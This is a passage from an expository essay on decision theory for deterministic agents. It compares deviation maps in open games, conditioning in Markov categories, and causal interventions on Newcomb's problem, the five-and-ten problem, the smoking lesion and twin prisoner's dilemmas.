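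Other results are less clear. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven experiments that compare defection rates when players know that the other player defected, know that the other cooperated, or don't know the other's move. In four of them, players who didn't know defected less often than players in either of the other conditions, by 3 to 14 percentage points. In the remaining three, their defection rate was between the other two rates or equal to the lower one. In all seven, between 10% and 33% of players who knew the other's move cooperated, though translucency predicts that none would. Those players must have had some other motive, which may also explain part of the cooperation among players who didn't know.

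Nobody had measured α when Capraro and Halpern wrote, and they don't present translucency as the only explanation. They cite evidence that people overestimate how easily others can read them, including liars who think their lies are more obvious than they are. People's belief that others can read them may well be mistaken even face to face. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had groups of three students talk and then play unannounced prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. The students couldn't reliably guess who had defected. Two other groups watched the conversations on video, and only the group that didn't know a game would follow came close to beating chance. Most of the data come from anonymous computer games, where players have nothing to detect, and Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring the belief with them from everyday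 life.

### Choosing the map

Capraro and Halpern point out that their results depend only on what a player believes the others would do. This is reasonable in a theory of human behaviour, where false beliefs can explain real choices. But an account of what a deterministic agent should do must also specify which beliefs about a switch are correct, and neither formalism does. The original question of what else would be different if the program returned B therefore remains open, now as the question of which map to use.

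Halpern and Pass do suggest a way to limit the choice. They consider structures in which a player's beliefs about the others can shift by at most ε when she imagines switching. At ε = 0 they recover the rationalizable strategies, and in the example of the two firms, a small ε can be enough for cooperation. The value of ε measures how far a map departs from the standard one, but we still have no rule for how large the departure should be. Demski and Garrabrant's idea of partial control over similar agents also lacks such a rule.

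For human players, we could study α experimentally by asking people to change their plans and recording how often their partners noticed. This doesn't work for deterministic twins, because an experimenter who edits one twin's code has to decide whether to edit the other's too, and that decision already amounts to choosing the map.

Changing the deviation map also doesn't help with the five-and-ten problem. With only one player, a profile is her own move, so any map that actually makes the deviation must send α to α. The five-and-ten agent makes its mistake when it works out the payoff rule from the code of its world, but here the modeller supplies that rule.

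The proposal does show exactly where the dispute about the twins lies. Two people who agree on the payoffs and on maximising can see that they disagree about the map, and can calculate what follows from each choice of map.

### What a different map does to composition

The standard rule for simultaneous play holds the second game's current move constant in the first game's continuation, which *Bayesian open games* calls the "apparent" outcome function. If k is the continuation for both games together, the replica map would require this instead:

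k₁(y₁) = the first component of k(y₁, y₁)

This only makes sense if both games have the same set of moves. The rule also depends on the fact that the second game contains a copy of the first player, which is not among the four parts of an open game. Suppose a machine that always cooperates replaces a twin who currently cooperates. The standard rule gives the first player the same continuation as before, since the second game still produces C. Under the replica map, defecting against the twin is worth 1, but for the machine we have to use the standard map, which makes defecting worth 3. A modeller can therefore no longer swap one component for another just because both accept the same inputs and behave in the same way.

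Observations cause a more serious problem. Suppose the twins share a strategy, but the first sees a red light and the second sees a blue one. If the shared strategy were "always cooperate", the first twin would get 2. If it were "cooperate on red, defect on blue", she would get 0. She plays C in both cases, so no function from her moves to payoffs can give both values. A continuation is such a function, so the open game would need a different kind of context here.

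A drawback of translucency is that the test of a new strategy depends on the player's current one, unlike in a standard decision. If others can detect a switch, the value of D depends on whether she was going to play C, so we can't build her continuation without knowing her current strategy.

Under the standard rule, we can still group the parts of a game in any order if we ignore how strategy profiles are bracketed. Composition is not strictly associative, because the profiles ((σ₁, σ₂), σ₃) and (σ₁, (σ₂, σ₃)) are different mathematical objects, but Ghani and colleagues treat games as the same when their strategy sets match up. Open games then form a symmetric monoidal category, which justifies drawing them as string diagrams. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (2017) states such a theorem with the rule for simultaneous play written out, and *The game semantics of game theory*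 (2019) deals with the bracketing in the same way.

These theorems cover only the standard deviation map. A calculation from the definitions shows how associativity can fail for other maps. Suppose there are three players, and each can cooperate, which lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises each other player's payoff by 2. Under the standard map, a player who cooperates just loses 1, so everyone defects. If the replica map links two players, each loses 1 by cooperating but gains 2 from her partner, so both cooperate.

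Suppose we use the replica rule to join two single players, and the standard rule to join the resulting pair to the remaining player. We need a convention like this because a pair's move is a list of two moves, which a single player can't copy. Grouping the first two players gives the equilibrium (C, C, D), while grouping the last two gives (D, C, C). The result therefore depends on how we group the players, even though the players and payoffs are the same.

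If all three are copies, the intended answer is presumably (C, C, C). We can get it by applying the replica map to the whole profile at once, and the grouping then makes no difference because the game is not built up in pairs. To get the same answer from pairs, each component would have to carry a label identifying its program, and every composite would have to reveal the labels and moves of all the players inside it. The composition rule could then link all the players with the same label. This would probably restore associativity, though we have not proved it, and it would give up much of the privacy that lets a modeller treat a component as a closed box.

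A modeller could instead keep the standard map and put the leak into the game by adding a wire that sometimes shows one player the other's move. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* studies such a game, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses how likely she is to cooperate when she can't see her partner's choice, when she sees cooperation, and when she sees defection. Both players still defect in every Nash equilibrium. A player who sees her partner's choice does better by defecting whatever that choice is, so her partner gains nothing by being seen to cooperate. Halpern and Pass considered modelling leaks explicitly but decided against it, partly because players could keep revising their plans in response to further leaks, which would make their strategies infinite.

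## Conditioning on the unchosen action in categorical probability

A modeller using the replica map stipulates that the other twin's move changes with the deviation. An evidential decision theorist would derive the change from a probability model by *conditioning*. She restricts the model to the cases in which the agent takes a given action, rescales the probabilities to add to 1, and averages the payoffs. *Markov categories* are a mathematical setting for building such models out of parts, as open games are for building games. The method gives an answer for every action with positive probability, but an exact model of a deterministic agent gives all but one action probability zero.

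### Boxes, wires and chance

A box in a Markov category stands for a process that may involve chance, and a wire carries a value from one process to the next. The simplest processes are *finite stochastic maps*. Such a map f from X to Y gives, for each input x, a probability f(y | x) for every output y, and these probabilities add to 1. A box with no input is just a probability distribution. To run f and then g, we sum over the values on the wire between them:

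(f then g)(z | x) = Σ f(y | x) g(z | y), summed over y

For two boxes side by side, we multiply their probabilities.

One special box copies a value and another discards it. Running any stochastic map and discarding the result is the same as discarding the input, because the probabilities add to 1. But copying the result is not generally the same as copying the input and running the map separately on each copy. If we toss a coin and copy the result, we get two heads or two tails, but if we toss two coins, we can also get one of each.

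A process is *deterministic* if copying its output has the same effect as copying its input and running the process on each copy. For a finite stochastic map, this means that f(y | x) must equal its own square, so every probability is 0 or 1. Determinism is therefore an algebraic property of the map from an agent's inputs to its outputs, and we can define it without describing how the agent works internally.

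Fritz (2019) developed this setting in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, building on earlier work by Peter Golubtsov and by Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs. He compares the usual foundations of probability to machine code, and his axioms to a high-level programming language. The axioms hold for finite probability, for Gaussian distributions, and for processes that have several possible outputs but no probabilities.

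Conditioning needs one more ingredient. Suppose a process f takes an input x and produces a pair (y, z). Discarding z leaves the *marginal* m, which gives the probability of y alone. A *conditional* of f is a process c that recovers z from x and y:

f(y, z | x) = m(y | x) c(z | x, y)

Fritz treats the existence of conditionals as an optional axiom for Markov categories, while *Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025) includes it in the definition.

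Where m(y | x) is positive, we can divide by it, and c is the ordinary conditional probability. Where m(y | x) is zero, both sides of the equation are zero whatever c is, so c can be any distribution. Two conditionals of the same process need to agree only *almost surely*, which means everywhere except at values of y that have probability zero.

An extra axiom requiring conditionals to be unique would not help. As Di Lavore and Román explain, it would leave at most one process from any X to any Y, so a fair coin and a biased one would be the same.

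### Constraints that can fail

In a Markov category every process produces an output, so we can't require two values to be equal. *Partial* Markov categories let processes fail. The main example uses *subdistributions*, whose probabilities add to at most 1, and the missing probability is the chance that the process fails. A *compare* box takes two values, outputs their shared value if they are equal, and otherwise fails. We observe that a variable has the value x by comparing it with x.

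Di Lavore and colleagues illustrate this with the Three Prisoners problem. A governor has randomly chosen one of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, to pardon. Prisoner A asks the warden who will be executed. The warden knows who has the pardon, never lies, and never tells A that A will die. If A has the pardon, the warden names B or C at random. The warden names B, and A concludes that his own chance of a pardon has risen to one half.

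Before the answer, the joint distribution is:

| Warden names | Pardoned | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | 1/6 |
| C | A | 1/6 |
| C | B | 1/3 |
| B | C | 1/3 |

Comparing the warden's answer with B deletes the two middle rows. This leaves 1/6 for A and 1/3 for C, a total of 1/2, which is the probability that the warden names B. *Normalising*, which means dividing by this total, gives A a chance of 1/3 and C a chance of 2/3. A's chance is unchanged and C's has doubled, although the warden's answer had no influence on the governor's earlier decision.

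Di Lavore and colleagues prove that we can normalise the earlier part of a process without changing the final result, provided we normalise again at the end. We can't do the same with the later part. For example, the warden names B with probability 1/2 if A has the pardon and with probability 1 if C has it. If we normalise that step separately for each possible pardon, both probabilities become 1, and we make prisoner A's mistake of concluding that A and C are equally likely to have been pardoned. A component of such a model therefore has to pass on its probability of failure along with its output.

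*Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025) calls normalisation "typically highly non-compositional". It marks normalisation in diagrams with a shaded box and gives rules for moving, merging and removing these boxes.

### Newcomb's problem as a diagram

Di Lavore and Román draw Newcomb's problem as a diagram with one box for the agent's action, one for the prediction and one for the payoff table. A compare box requires the action and the prediction to be equal. To evaluate an action x, they add a second comparison between the agent's action and x, normalise, and take the average payoff. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest average.

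The program gives each of the agent's two actions and each of the two predictions a probability of ½, so each of the four combinations starts with a weight of ¼. The constraint deletes the two combinations in which the prediction is wrong. Observing that the agent takes one box leaves a single case, which has weight ¼ and pays 1000. After normalising, the expected payoff is 1000. The same steps give 1 for taking both boxes, so argmax selects one box.

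The calculation produces a function from actions to payoffs, the same kind an open game receives as its continuation. For a unilateral deviation with the prediction fixed at one box, the function would instead give 1000 for taking one box and 1001 for taking two.

The agent's prior of ½ has no effect on the answer. If the prior probability of taking one box is q, the two surviving cases have weights q/2 and (1 − q)/2, and normalising cancels both factors. The calculation only requires that q is neither 0 nor 1.

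We can extend the model to a predictor that is right with probability p, whichever action the agent takes. Instead of deleting the mismatched combinations, we multiply the weight of each match by p and of each mismatch by 1 − p. The expected payoffs are then:

One box: 1000p + 0(1 − p) = 1000p

Two boxes: 1p + 1001(1 − p) = 1001 − 1000p

| Accuracy p | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 501 |
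| 0.5005 | 500.5 | 500.5 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 101 |
| 1 | 1000 | 1 |

Taking one box is better whenever p exceeds 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough.

The same calculation gives a less attractive answer in the *smoking lesion* problem. In an imaginary world, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking adds 1 to a person's payoff and cancer subtracts 1000. Suppose half the population has the gene, everyone with it gets cancer and nobody else does, and 90% of carriers smoke but only 10% of other people do. Given that someone smokes, the probability of cancer is 0.9, so the expected payoff is 1 − 900 = −899. Given that someone doesn't smoke, the probability of cancer is 0.1, so the expected payoff is −100. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends not smoking, even though smoking would add 1 to any given person's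 payoff and change nothing else.

Di Lavore and Román point out that this result depends on an assumption usually left implicit, that the choice to smoke is correlated with the desire to smoke. The diagram has to show that connection, so a critic can challenge it. An agent that already knows how strongly it desires to smoke might learn nothing more about its genes from its choice. But if the correlation remains, conditioning treats the gene just as it treats Newcomb's predictor.

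They also consider a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and find that evidential decision theory still recommends taking one box. Their recipe conditions on the action but not on what the agent sees. If we condition on both, and the predictor is even slightly fallible, an agent who sees a full box gets 1000 from taking it alone and 1001 from taking both, so it should take both. If the predictor is perfect, the combination of a full box and an agent who takes both violates the constraint, so conditioning on it leaves no cases.

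### Conditioning on an action that has probability zero

This problem can arise without a perfect predictor. Suppose we replace the ½–½ prior in the Newcomb diagram with an agent that always takes both boxes. Observing that it takes one box removes every case and leaves the *zero subdistribution*, in which every outcome has weight 0. We can't normalise this because we would have to divide by zero.

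Another of Di Lavore and Román's examples suggests where a positive prior might come from. In *Death in Damascus*, Death has promised to come for a merchant the next day, and the merchant can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts which city the merchant's strategy will take him to. The program picks the merchant at random from a population in which a third always flee, a third always stay and a third toss a coin. Against a coin-tosser, Death can only toss a coin too. If survival is worth 1000 and the journey −1, the expected value is 0 for staying, −1 for fleeing and 499.5 for tossing a coin.

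Each merchant has a fixed strategy, but all three strategies have positive probability because the program doesn't reveal in advance which merchant it will pick. This makes sense for an observer who knows the population but hasn't met the merchant. A merchant who has read his own program knows which third he belongs to, so two of the three conditional payoffs are undefined for him.

There are two conventions for conditioning on an impossible value. In an ordinary Markov category, the conditional at that value can be any distribution. In the category of subdistributions, Di Lavore and Román choose the conditional that fails with certainty. Jacobs and colleagues also prefer this choice because it adds no "arbitrary, junk information", and they say that one can't update on evidence that contradicts one's prior beliefs.

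Failing is better than inventing a payoff, but it gives argmax no value for the unchosen action. We also shouldn't treat failure as a payoff of 0, which is what averaging payoffs over the zero subdistribution gives, because subtracting a constant from every payoff could then change an agent's choice, and it shouldn't. An agent certain to take the $5 would value the $5 at 5 and the $10 at 0, and would take the $5. If we subtracted 20 from every payoff, the $5 would be worth −15 and the $10 would still be worth 0, so the agent would prefer the $10.

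The five-and-ten problem shows how much freedom the definition leaves. What follows is worked out from the definitions and isn't a published result. Consider the pair (action, payoff). If the agent is certain to take the $5, the joint distribution puts all its probability on (5, 5). A conditional from actions to payoffs must give 5 at the $5, but the equation places no restriction on its value at the $10. All of these are valid:

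| Payoff assigned to the $10 | How the conditional arises | What argmax selects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | It follows the universe program, which pays out what the agent takes | $10 |
| 5 | It ignores the action | Either |
| 0 | An arbitrary choice | $5 |
| None | It fails (subdistributions only) | No comparison possible |

The value of 5 comes from a general construction. Di Lavore and colleagues show that when a joint process is deterministic, we can always get a conditional by ignoring the observed value and running the process again. Here the process always produces (5, 5), so this conditional gives a payoff of 5 whichever bill we ask about.

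Requiring the agent's prediction of itself to be correct would rule out the accurate conditional value, 10, and allow the spurious value, 0. The agent is certain that it will take the $5. If the conditional gives 10 for the $10, argmax selects the $10, and the prediction is wrong. If the conditional gives 0, argmax selects the $5, as predicted. This problem arises without proof search or Löb's theorem.

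Some events of probability zero are less troublesome. A continuous quantity, such as a length, has probability zero of taking any exact value, yet we want to condition on measurements of it. For such cases, Di Lavore and colleagues add *exact observations* to a Markov category as new boxes. The main rule is that if we copy a value and observe x on one copy, we can replace the other copy with x.

This doesn't settle the value of taking the $10. Suppose the agent's action is 5. We copy it, observe 10 on one copy, and send the other to the universe program. Because 5 is deterministic, we can replace the copying step with two separate 5s, and the universe then receives 5 and pays 5. If we instead apply the rule for observations first, it replaces the other copy with 10, and the universe pays 10. Both rewrites are valid, so the diagram equals both an impossible observation with a payoff of 5 and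 one with a payoff of 10, and it doesn't determine which payoff to use. This isn't a contradiction, because the construction adds no equations between ordinary processes, and 5 and 10 are equal only alongside the impossible observation.

The original model still contains the right answer, because the universe is a separate box whose output at 10 is 10. We lose this information when we combine the agent and the universe into a single joint distribution and try to recover the universe by conditioning, much as a closed game loses the payoffs of its open parts. To use the universe's box directly, we would have to disconnect it from the agent, which is an intervention rather than an observation.

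### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues model agents that spread their belief over hypothetical universes that include the agents themselves. They keep the evidential approach and use the grain of uncertainty to keep every action's probability above zero, which makes the conditionals unique. An agent's *embedded best response* is the policy with the highest expected reward when the agent uses these conditionals as its model of the environment.

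The agent also learns from its own actions. Let w(λ) be the probability it currently assigns to universe λ, and let λ(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a in that universe. After taking a, the agent changes its probabilities to:

w(λ | a) = w(λ) λ(a) / Σ w(λ′) λ′(a), summed over all universes λ′

An action that is likely in some universes and unlikely in others is evidence about which universe the agent is in, including what the other agents there are like. A causal version would update the probabilities of the universes only in response to observations. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version partly because it allows new forms of cooperation. They also note that current foundation models are trained to predict sequences, so they estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

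They define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about how its behaviour is correlated with that of others. An *embedded equilibrium* uses the agents' actual similarities, and is meant as the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium. Twins who know they are identical can cooperate in an embedded equilibrium.

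By their convergence theorem, the agents come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, and under further conditions they approach an embedded equilibrium. The theorem requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that each agent gives positive probability to the universe it is really in. That universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on its beliefs, so adding the true universe to the agent's hypotheses can change the policy and therefore change the true universe.

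This example, again worked from the definitions, shows what can happen without a grain of truth. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each assigns probability 0.45 to a universe in which both always cooperate, 0.45 to one in which both always defect, and 0.1 to one in which both choose at random.

In the first round, cooperating is worth 1.9 and defecting 1.1, so both cooperate. This rules out the universe in which both always defect. In the second round, cooperating is worth about 1.97, but defecting is worth 2, because the only remaining universe in which an agent can defect is the random one. Both therefore defect and get 1. They are now certain that they are in the random universe, and they defect in every later round. Every history has positive probability, so the grain of uncertainty holds, but none of the agents'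 hypotheses describes what they actually do.

The full framework, *embedded universal predictive intelligence*, deals with this by using a much larger set of hypotheses. The set includes every universe that a computer program can generate, and simpler universes get a higher prior probability. To include universes with agents like the predicting agent itself, Meulemans and colleagues construct a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that can handle programs that themselves use the predictor, and prove that one exists. They also show that this prior builds in some correlation between an agent and its surroundings, since a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

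However, even a grain of truth doesn't ensure accurate beliefs about actions the agent never takes. The theorem guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to the true ones almost surely under the true universe's probabilities. If the agent's policy is deterministic, every action it doesn't take has probability zero there, so its predictions about what would follow those actions can stay wrong indefinitely. An agent that always takes the $5 because it undervalues the $10 is playing a best response to its beliefs, so it seems to meet the description of a subjective embedded equilibrium.

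## Causal intervention on the action in Markov categories

We can find what the $10 is worth to an agent that is certain to take the $5 by replacing the agent's box with one that always outputs 10 and leaving the universe's box unchanged. This replacement is called an *intervention*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed the theory of interventions to distinguish causation from correlation, and category theorists have since restated it in string diagrams.

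### Models built from mechanisms

In *Causal models in string diagrams*, Lorenz and Tull (2023) define a causal model as a string diagram with one box for each variable. This box, called the variable's *mechanism*, takes the variable's direct causes as inputs and outputs the variable. Wires copy each output to the boxes that take it as an input, and the diagram has no cycles.

Lorenz and Tull treat the mechanisms as given, whereas a more common approach derives them from a joint distribution by conditioning. Conditioning does not determine what a mechanism does at inputs of probability zero, yet this can affect the result of an intervention. In the five-and-ten problem, taking the $10 is such an input, so their definition requires the modeller to specify what the universe does when the agent takes it.

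In a *functional causal model*, every mechanism is a deterministic function that computes a variable from its direct causes and a background variable of its own. The background variables are independent, and all the randomness is in them. We can write any finite stochastic map as a deterministic function with an extra random input, usually in many different ways.

An intervention, in Lorenz and Tull's general sense, replaces some of the mechanisms and keeps the same variables. The most common kind, a *do-intervention*, replaces a mechanism with a constant. *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery* (Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi, 2018) uses a *cut*, which replaces the mechanism with a uniformly random value, as a randomised trial would.

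They adapt an example from Pearl. In it, smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and a hidden factor, such as a gene, may affect both smoking and cancer. In their made-up data, 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers have cancer. After the cut disconnects smoking from the hidden factor, the rates become 54% and 25%. Smoking still roughly doubles the risk, but part of the original difference came from the hidden factor.

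We can calculate these rates without observing that factor. We compare people with and without tar separately among smokers and non-smokers, then average over the population, which gives a cancer risk of 76% with tar and 23% without. Since 59% of smokers have tar, the rate for people made to smoke is 0.59 × 0.76 + 0.41 × 0.23, or about 0.54.

In the smoking lesion problem, intervening gives a different answer from conditioning. Intervening leaves the gene's box unchanged, so the probability of cancer is ½ whether or not we make the person smoke. Smoking is worth 1 − 500 = −499 and not smoking is worth −500, whereas conditioning gave −899 and −100. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor foresaw one-boxing with probability q. Replacing the agent's action doesn't change q, so taking one box is worth 1000q and taking both is worth 1000q + 1. These are the answers causal decision theorists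 give.

### Mary's aspirin

Mary woke up with a headache. Would she have woken up with a headache if she had taken an aspirin last night? Lorenz and Tull use this question to show how to combine an intervention with an observation. Let X be 1 if Mary takes an aspirin and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if she wakes up with a headache and 0 otherwise. A function f_X computes X from a background variable U_X, and f_Y computes Y from X and a second background variable U_Y.

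If we knew that U_Y had the value b, the answer would be f_Y(1, b). Usually we don't know this, so the procedure is:

1. Draw the model twice, once for the actual night and once for the counterfactual one, and connect both copies to the same U_X and U_Y. This is how the model keeps everything else the same.
2. In the actual copy, condition on X = 0 and Y = 1. This changes the probabilities of the background variables.
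3. In the counterfactual copy, replace f_X with the constant 1.
4. Read off the probability of a headache in the counterfactual copy.

Lorenz and Tull don't give numbers, so suppose that U_Y divides people into four types. The last two columns give two possible models:

| Type | Headache without aspirin? | Headache with aspirin? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | yes | yes | 0.2 | 0.3 |
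| Cured by aspirin | yes | no | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Harmed by aspirin | no | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| Never | no | no | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In Model 1, Mary's headache rules out the last two types, so the probability that she would still have had a headache if she had taken an aspirin is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. For someone we know nothing about, the probability of a headache after being made to take an aspirin is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Lorenz and Tull stress this difference between asking what happens if someone intervenes and asking a counterfactual question, which also depends on what happened in the actual case.

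Model 2 gives the same results in any experiment that assigns people to take aspirin or go without: 50% of people without aspirin get headaches, and 30% of people with it do. But Mary's counterfactual probability is now 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The stochastic map from aspirin to headaches is the same in both models, and only the functions and background variables that produce it differ. This is why Lorenz and Tull define counterfactuals for functional models.

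The two questions can have very different answers. In a medical example from *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, a patient has a 25% chance of survival if doctors impose the treatment and a 40% chance if they withhold it. But for a patient who went untreated and died, the chance of survival with treatment would have been only 1 in 46.

### The payoff from the move the agent doesn't make

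We can follow the same steps for an agent that is certain to take the $5. In the actual copy, the agent's box outputs 5 and the universe's box pays 5, so conditioning on the observed action changes nothing. In the counterfactual copy, we replace the agent's box with the constant 10, and the universe's box pays 10. We never divide by zero, because we never condition on the agent taking the $10, which has probability zero.

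This is nearly the same calculation as evaluating a continuation k at a move the player doesn't make:

| Step | Open game | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Make a gap | Treat the player's move as the argument of k | Remove the agent's box and leave its output wire open |
| Keep the rest | The other players' strategies and the payoff rule | All other mechanisms and the background variables |
| Fill the gap | Apply k to 10 | Attach the constant 10 |
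| Read the payoff | k(10) = 10 | The universe's box outputs 10 |

Lorenz and Tull call a diagram with open inputs an *open causal model*. Jacobs and colleagues describe the surgery as punching a hole in the diagram, the same kind of hole that a game theorist leaves for the player's move.

The two methods also agree when another player responds. In the entry game, suppose the entrant stays out and the incumbent's strategy is to fight if the entrant comes in. If we replace the entrant's box with the constant "in", the incumbent's box receives "in" and outputs "fight", so the entrant gets −1, which equals k′(in). Both calculations hold the incumbent's strategy fixed and let its move change.

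For the two methods to agree in general, the causal model must have the same wiring as the game. The boxes we leave unchanged must be the other players' strategies and the payoff rule, and the player's choice must affect the payoffs only through the wire we cut. We must also condition only on what the player had observed when she moved. Suppose she bets $1 on heads at even odds, and a fair coin then lands tails. If we condition on tails, she would have won $1 by betting on tails. An equilibrium check averages over both outcomes, so either bet has an expected payoff of $0 and her bet on heads is a best response.

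Open games test whole strategies as well as single moves. The intervention that corresponds to changing a whole strategy replaces the player's box with another that has the same inputs, which Lorenz and Tull's definition allows.

Surgery removes the problem of zero probabilities, but an embedded agent would still have to find its own box in the diagram.

### A small miracle

In a deterministic world, the agent's action has causes. Suppose we add them to the diagram, so that a series of boxes leads from the state of the world long ago to the agent's choice of $5. When we replace the agent's box with the constant 10, the earlier boxes don't change, so the counterfactual copy has the same past. That past and the laws of nature together imply that the agent takes the $5, but in the copy it takes the $10, which means the laws don't hold at the box we replaced.

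David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals has the same feature. For Lewis, "if A were the case, C would be" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, describes these worlds when A is an ordinary action. Suppose Richard Nixon doesn't press the button on his washing machine. The closest worlds in which he does match ours until shortly before that moment. Then a small miracle occurs, perhaps an extra neuron firing in his brain, and afterwards everything follows our laws again. Lorenz and Tull regard a do-intervention as a formal version of this miracle, but they note that Pearl's and Lewis's theories differ in other important ways.

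According to Lewis, this does not mean that an agent in a deterministic world can break the laws of nature. If Nixon had pressed the button, a law would have been broken before he acted, but he would not have caused the violation. *Counterfactuals in Branching Time* (2021) repeats a complaint that this position is ambivalent. Once histories can depart from the laws at such points, they branch in almost the same way as in a world where the laws leave the future open.

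*Strong Determinism* (2022) considers a more extreme case, in which the laws allow only one history of the whole universe. If a supposition contradicts that history, no lawful world fits it, so every counterfactual that begins with it is vacuously true. One response the paper discusses is to read counterfactuals as claims about parts of the universe. An open diagram naturally describes such a part, since its inputs come from outside and we can vary them without asking how the rest of the universe would have produced them.

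### Bets on the past and the laws

Ahmed's draft argues that causal decision theory leads people to take bets they are certain to lose. Suzie can raise her hand or lower it, and each action commits her to a bet on a proposition P. According to P, the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. She is certain that the world is deterministic. Her payoffs in dollars are:

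| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raises her hand** | 10 | −1 |
| **Lowers her hand** | 1 | −10 |

If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. It seems obvious that she should lower it.

A causal decision theorist weights the payoffs by how likely P would be if Suzie performed each action. P depends on the distant past, and in the closest worlds that past is the same whatever she does. If p is her probability for P, raising her hand has expected payoff 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 and lowering it has expected payoff p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Raising it is better by 9 for every value of p. A do-intervention gives the same result, because it cuts the wire from the past to her action but keeps the wire from the past to P.

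The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, since only two of the four outcomes can occur. A defender of causal decision theory might say that if P is false, Suzie at least does better to lose $1 than $10. But if P is false, she could lose $10 only if the laws of nature failed, and she is certain that they hold.

In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow (2021) blames the standard theories of counterfactuals. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and $0 if there is one. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. On Lewis's theory, if you are going to take *a* and get $10, *b* would have come with a miracle and paid $11. If you are going to take *b* and get $1, *a* would have come with a miracle and paid nothing. So *b*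 looks better either way, although you are certain that it pays $1 and that *a* pays $10.

Some philosophers avoid miracles by saying that if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been different. The same problem then arises for a bet on the initial conditions.

Gallow's solution keeps fixed everything that your choice doesn't causally influence, including both the laws and the initial conditions. In both cases, bet a is then worth $10 and bet b is worth $1. The solution requires rejecting a principle of logic that standard theories accept: if Q and R would both be true on some supposition, then anything they jointly entail would also be true on that supposition. On Gallow's view, the past and the laws would both have been the same if you had chosen differently, and together they entail that you would not have chosen differently.

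*Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* gives a model of a bet that the laws are violated. Let B be 1 if you take the bet, M be 1 if there is a miracle, and W be 1 if you win, so that W = B × M. B has no effect on M in this model, so if we set B to 1, M stays 0 and you don't win. Causal models therefore already give Gallow's answer, provided the modeller makes M a separate variable.

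This doesn't help with Suzie's bet. If both the past and the laws stay fixed, P has the same truth value whatever she does, and raising her hand is still better by 9. In Gallow's two bets, unlike hers, the person choosing already knows which column is actual.

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* also defends causal decision theory by revising how it treats the laws. It proposes either adding impossible worlds to Lewis's theory or describing the bets with terms that refer to the same thing in every possible world. Other philosophers have replied that these bets are not genuine decisions, or that they are too strange for our judgements about them to be reliable. But in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga considers a broad class of theories that evaluate an action by supposing that the agent performs it, and argues that none of them gives the answers causal decision theorists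 want in both Newcomb's problem and a bet on the laws.

None of this affects the five-and-ten problem. The payoff there depends on the past only through the agent's action, so cutting the action off from its causes doesn't change anything else that matters. Problems arise when the causes of the action also affect the payoff in some other way, as the past does in Suzie's bet.

### One box or two

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the shared program causes the action and also affects the payoff in another way. Surgery has a further difficulty here, which follows from the definition of a deterministic map. Copying the output of such a map is equivalent to copying the input and running the map on each copy. The following calculation is derived from the definitions and is not a published result.

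Let f be the twins' program, and suppose that it defects. We can draw the twins in two ways:

- One box f produces a move, and a copy box sends that move to both players' places in the payoff table.
- Two boxes, both labelled f, each produce one player's move.

Because f is deterministic, both diagrams denote the same map, which always produces (D, D) and gives each twin a payoff of 1. Replacing f with the constant C in the first diagram changes the moves to (C, C), because the copy box sends C to both places. In the second diagram, replacing only the first player's f with C changes the moves to (C, D).

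| Diagram | Moves before | Moves with C in one box | First twin's payoff from C, D | Argmax selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, output copied | (D, D) | (C, C) | 2, 1 | C |
| Two boxes | (D, D) | (C, D) | 0, 1 | D |

The first diagram gives the replica map and the second gives the standard deviation map, so the earlier choice between deviation maps is now a choice between diagrams.

When the program is deterministic, observations can't settle which diagram is right, because the players' moves always match in both. If the program tossed a fair coin, observations could settle it, because the moves would always match in the first diagram but could differ in the second.

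Surgery therefore can't be an operation on maps. If it were, applying it to the same map would always give the same result, but here one map leads to both (C, C) and (C, D). Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi's definitions separate the diagrams, which they call syntax, from the stochastic maps that interpret them. A cut changes the diagram, and we then calculate the new map from the changed diagram. *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) likewise defines causal effects in the syntactic category of a graph, before any probabilities are assigned.

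Even in the second diagram, the result depends on how we label the boxes. In Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi's definition, a cut replaces every box that outputs the chosen variable. If both twins' moves count as the same variable, the cut replaces both boxes. Lorenz and Tull require different labels for wires that don't come from the same copy box, so the twins' moves are separate variables and we can replace one without the other.

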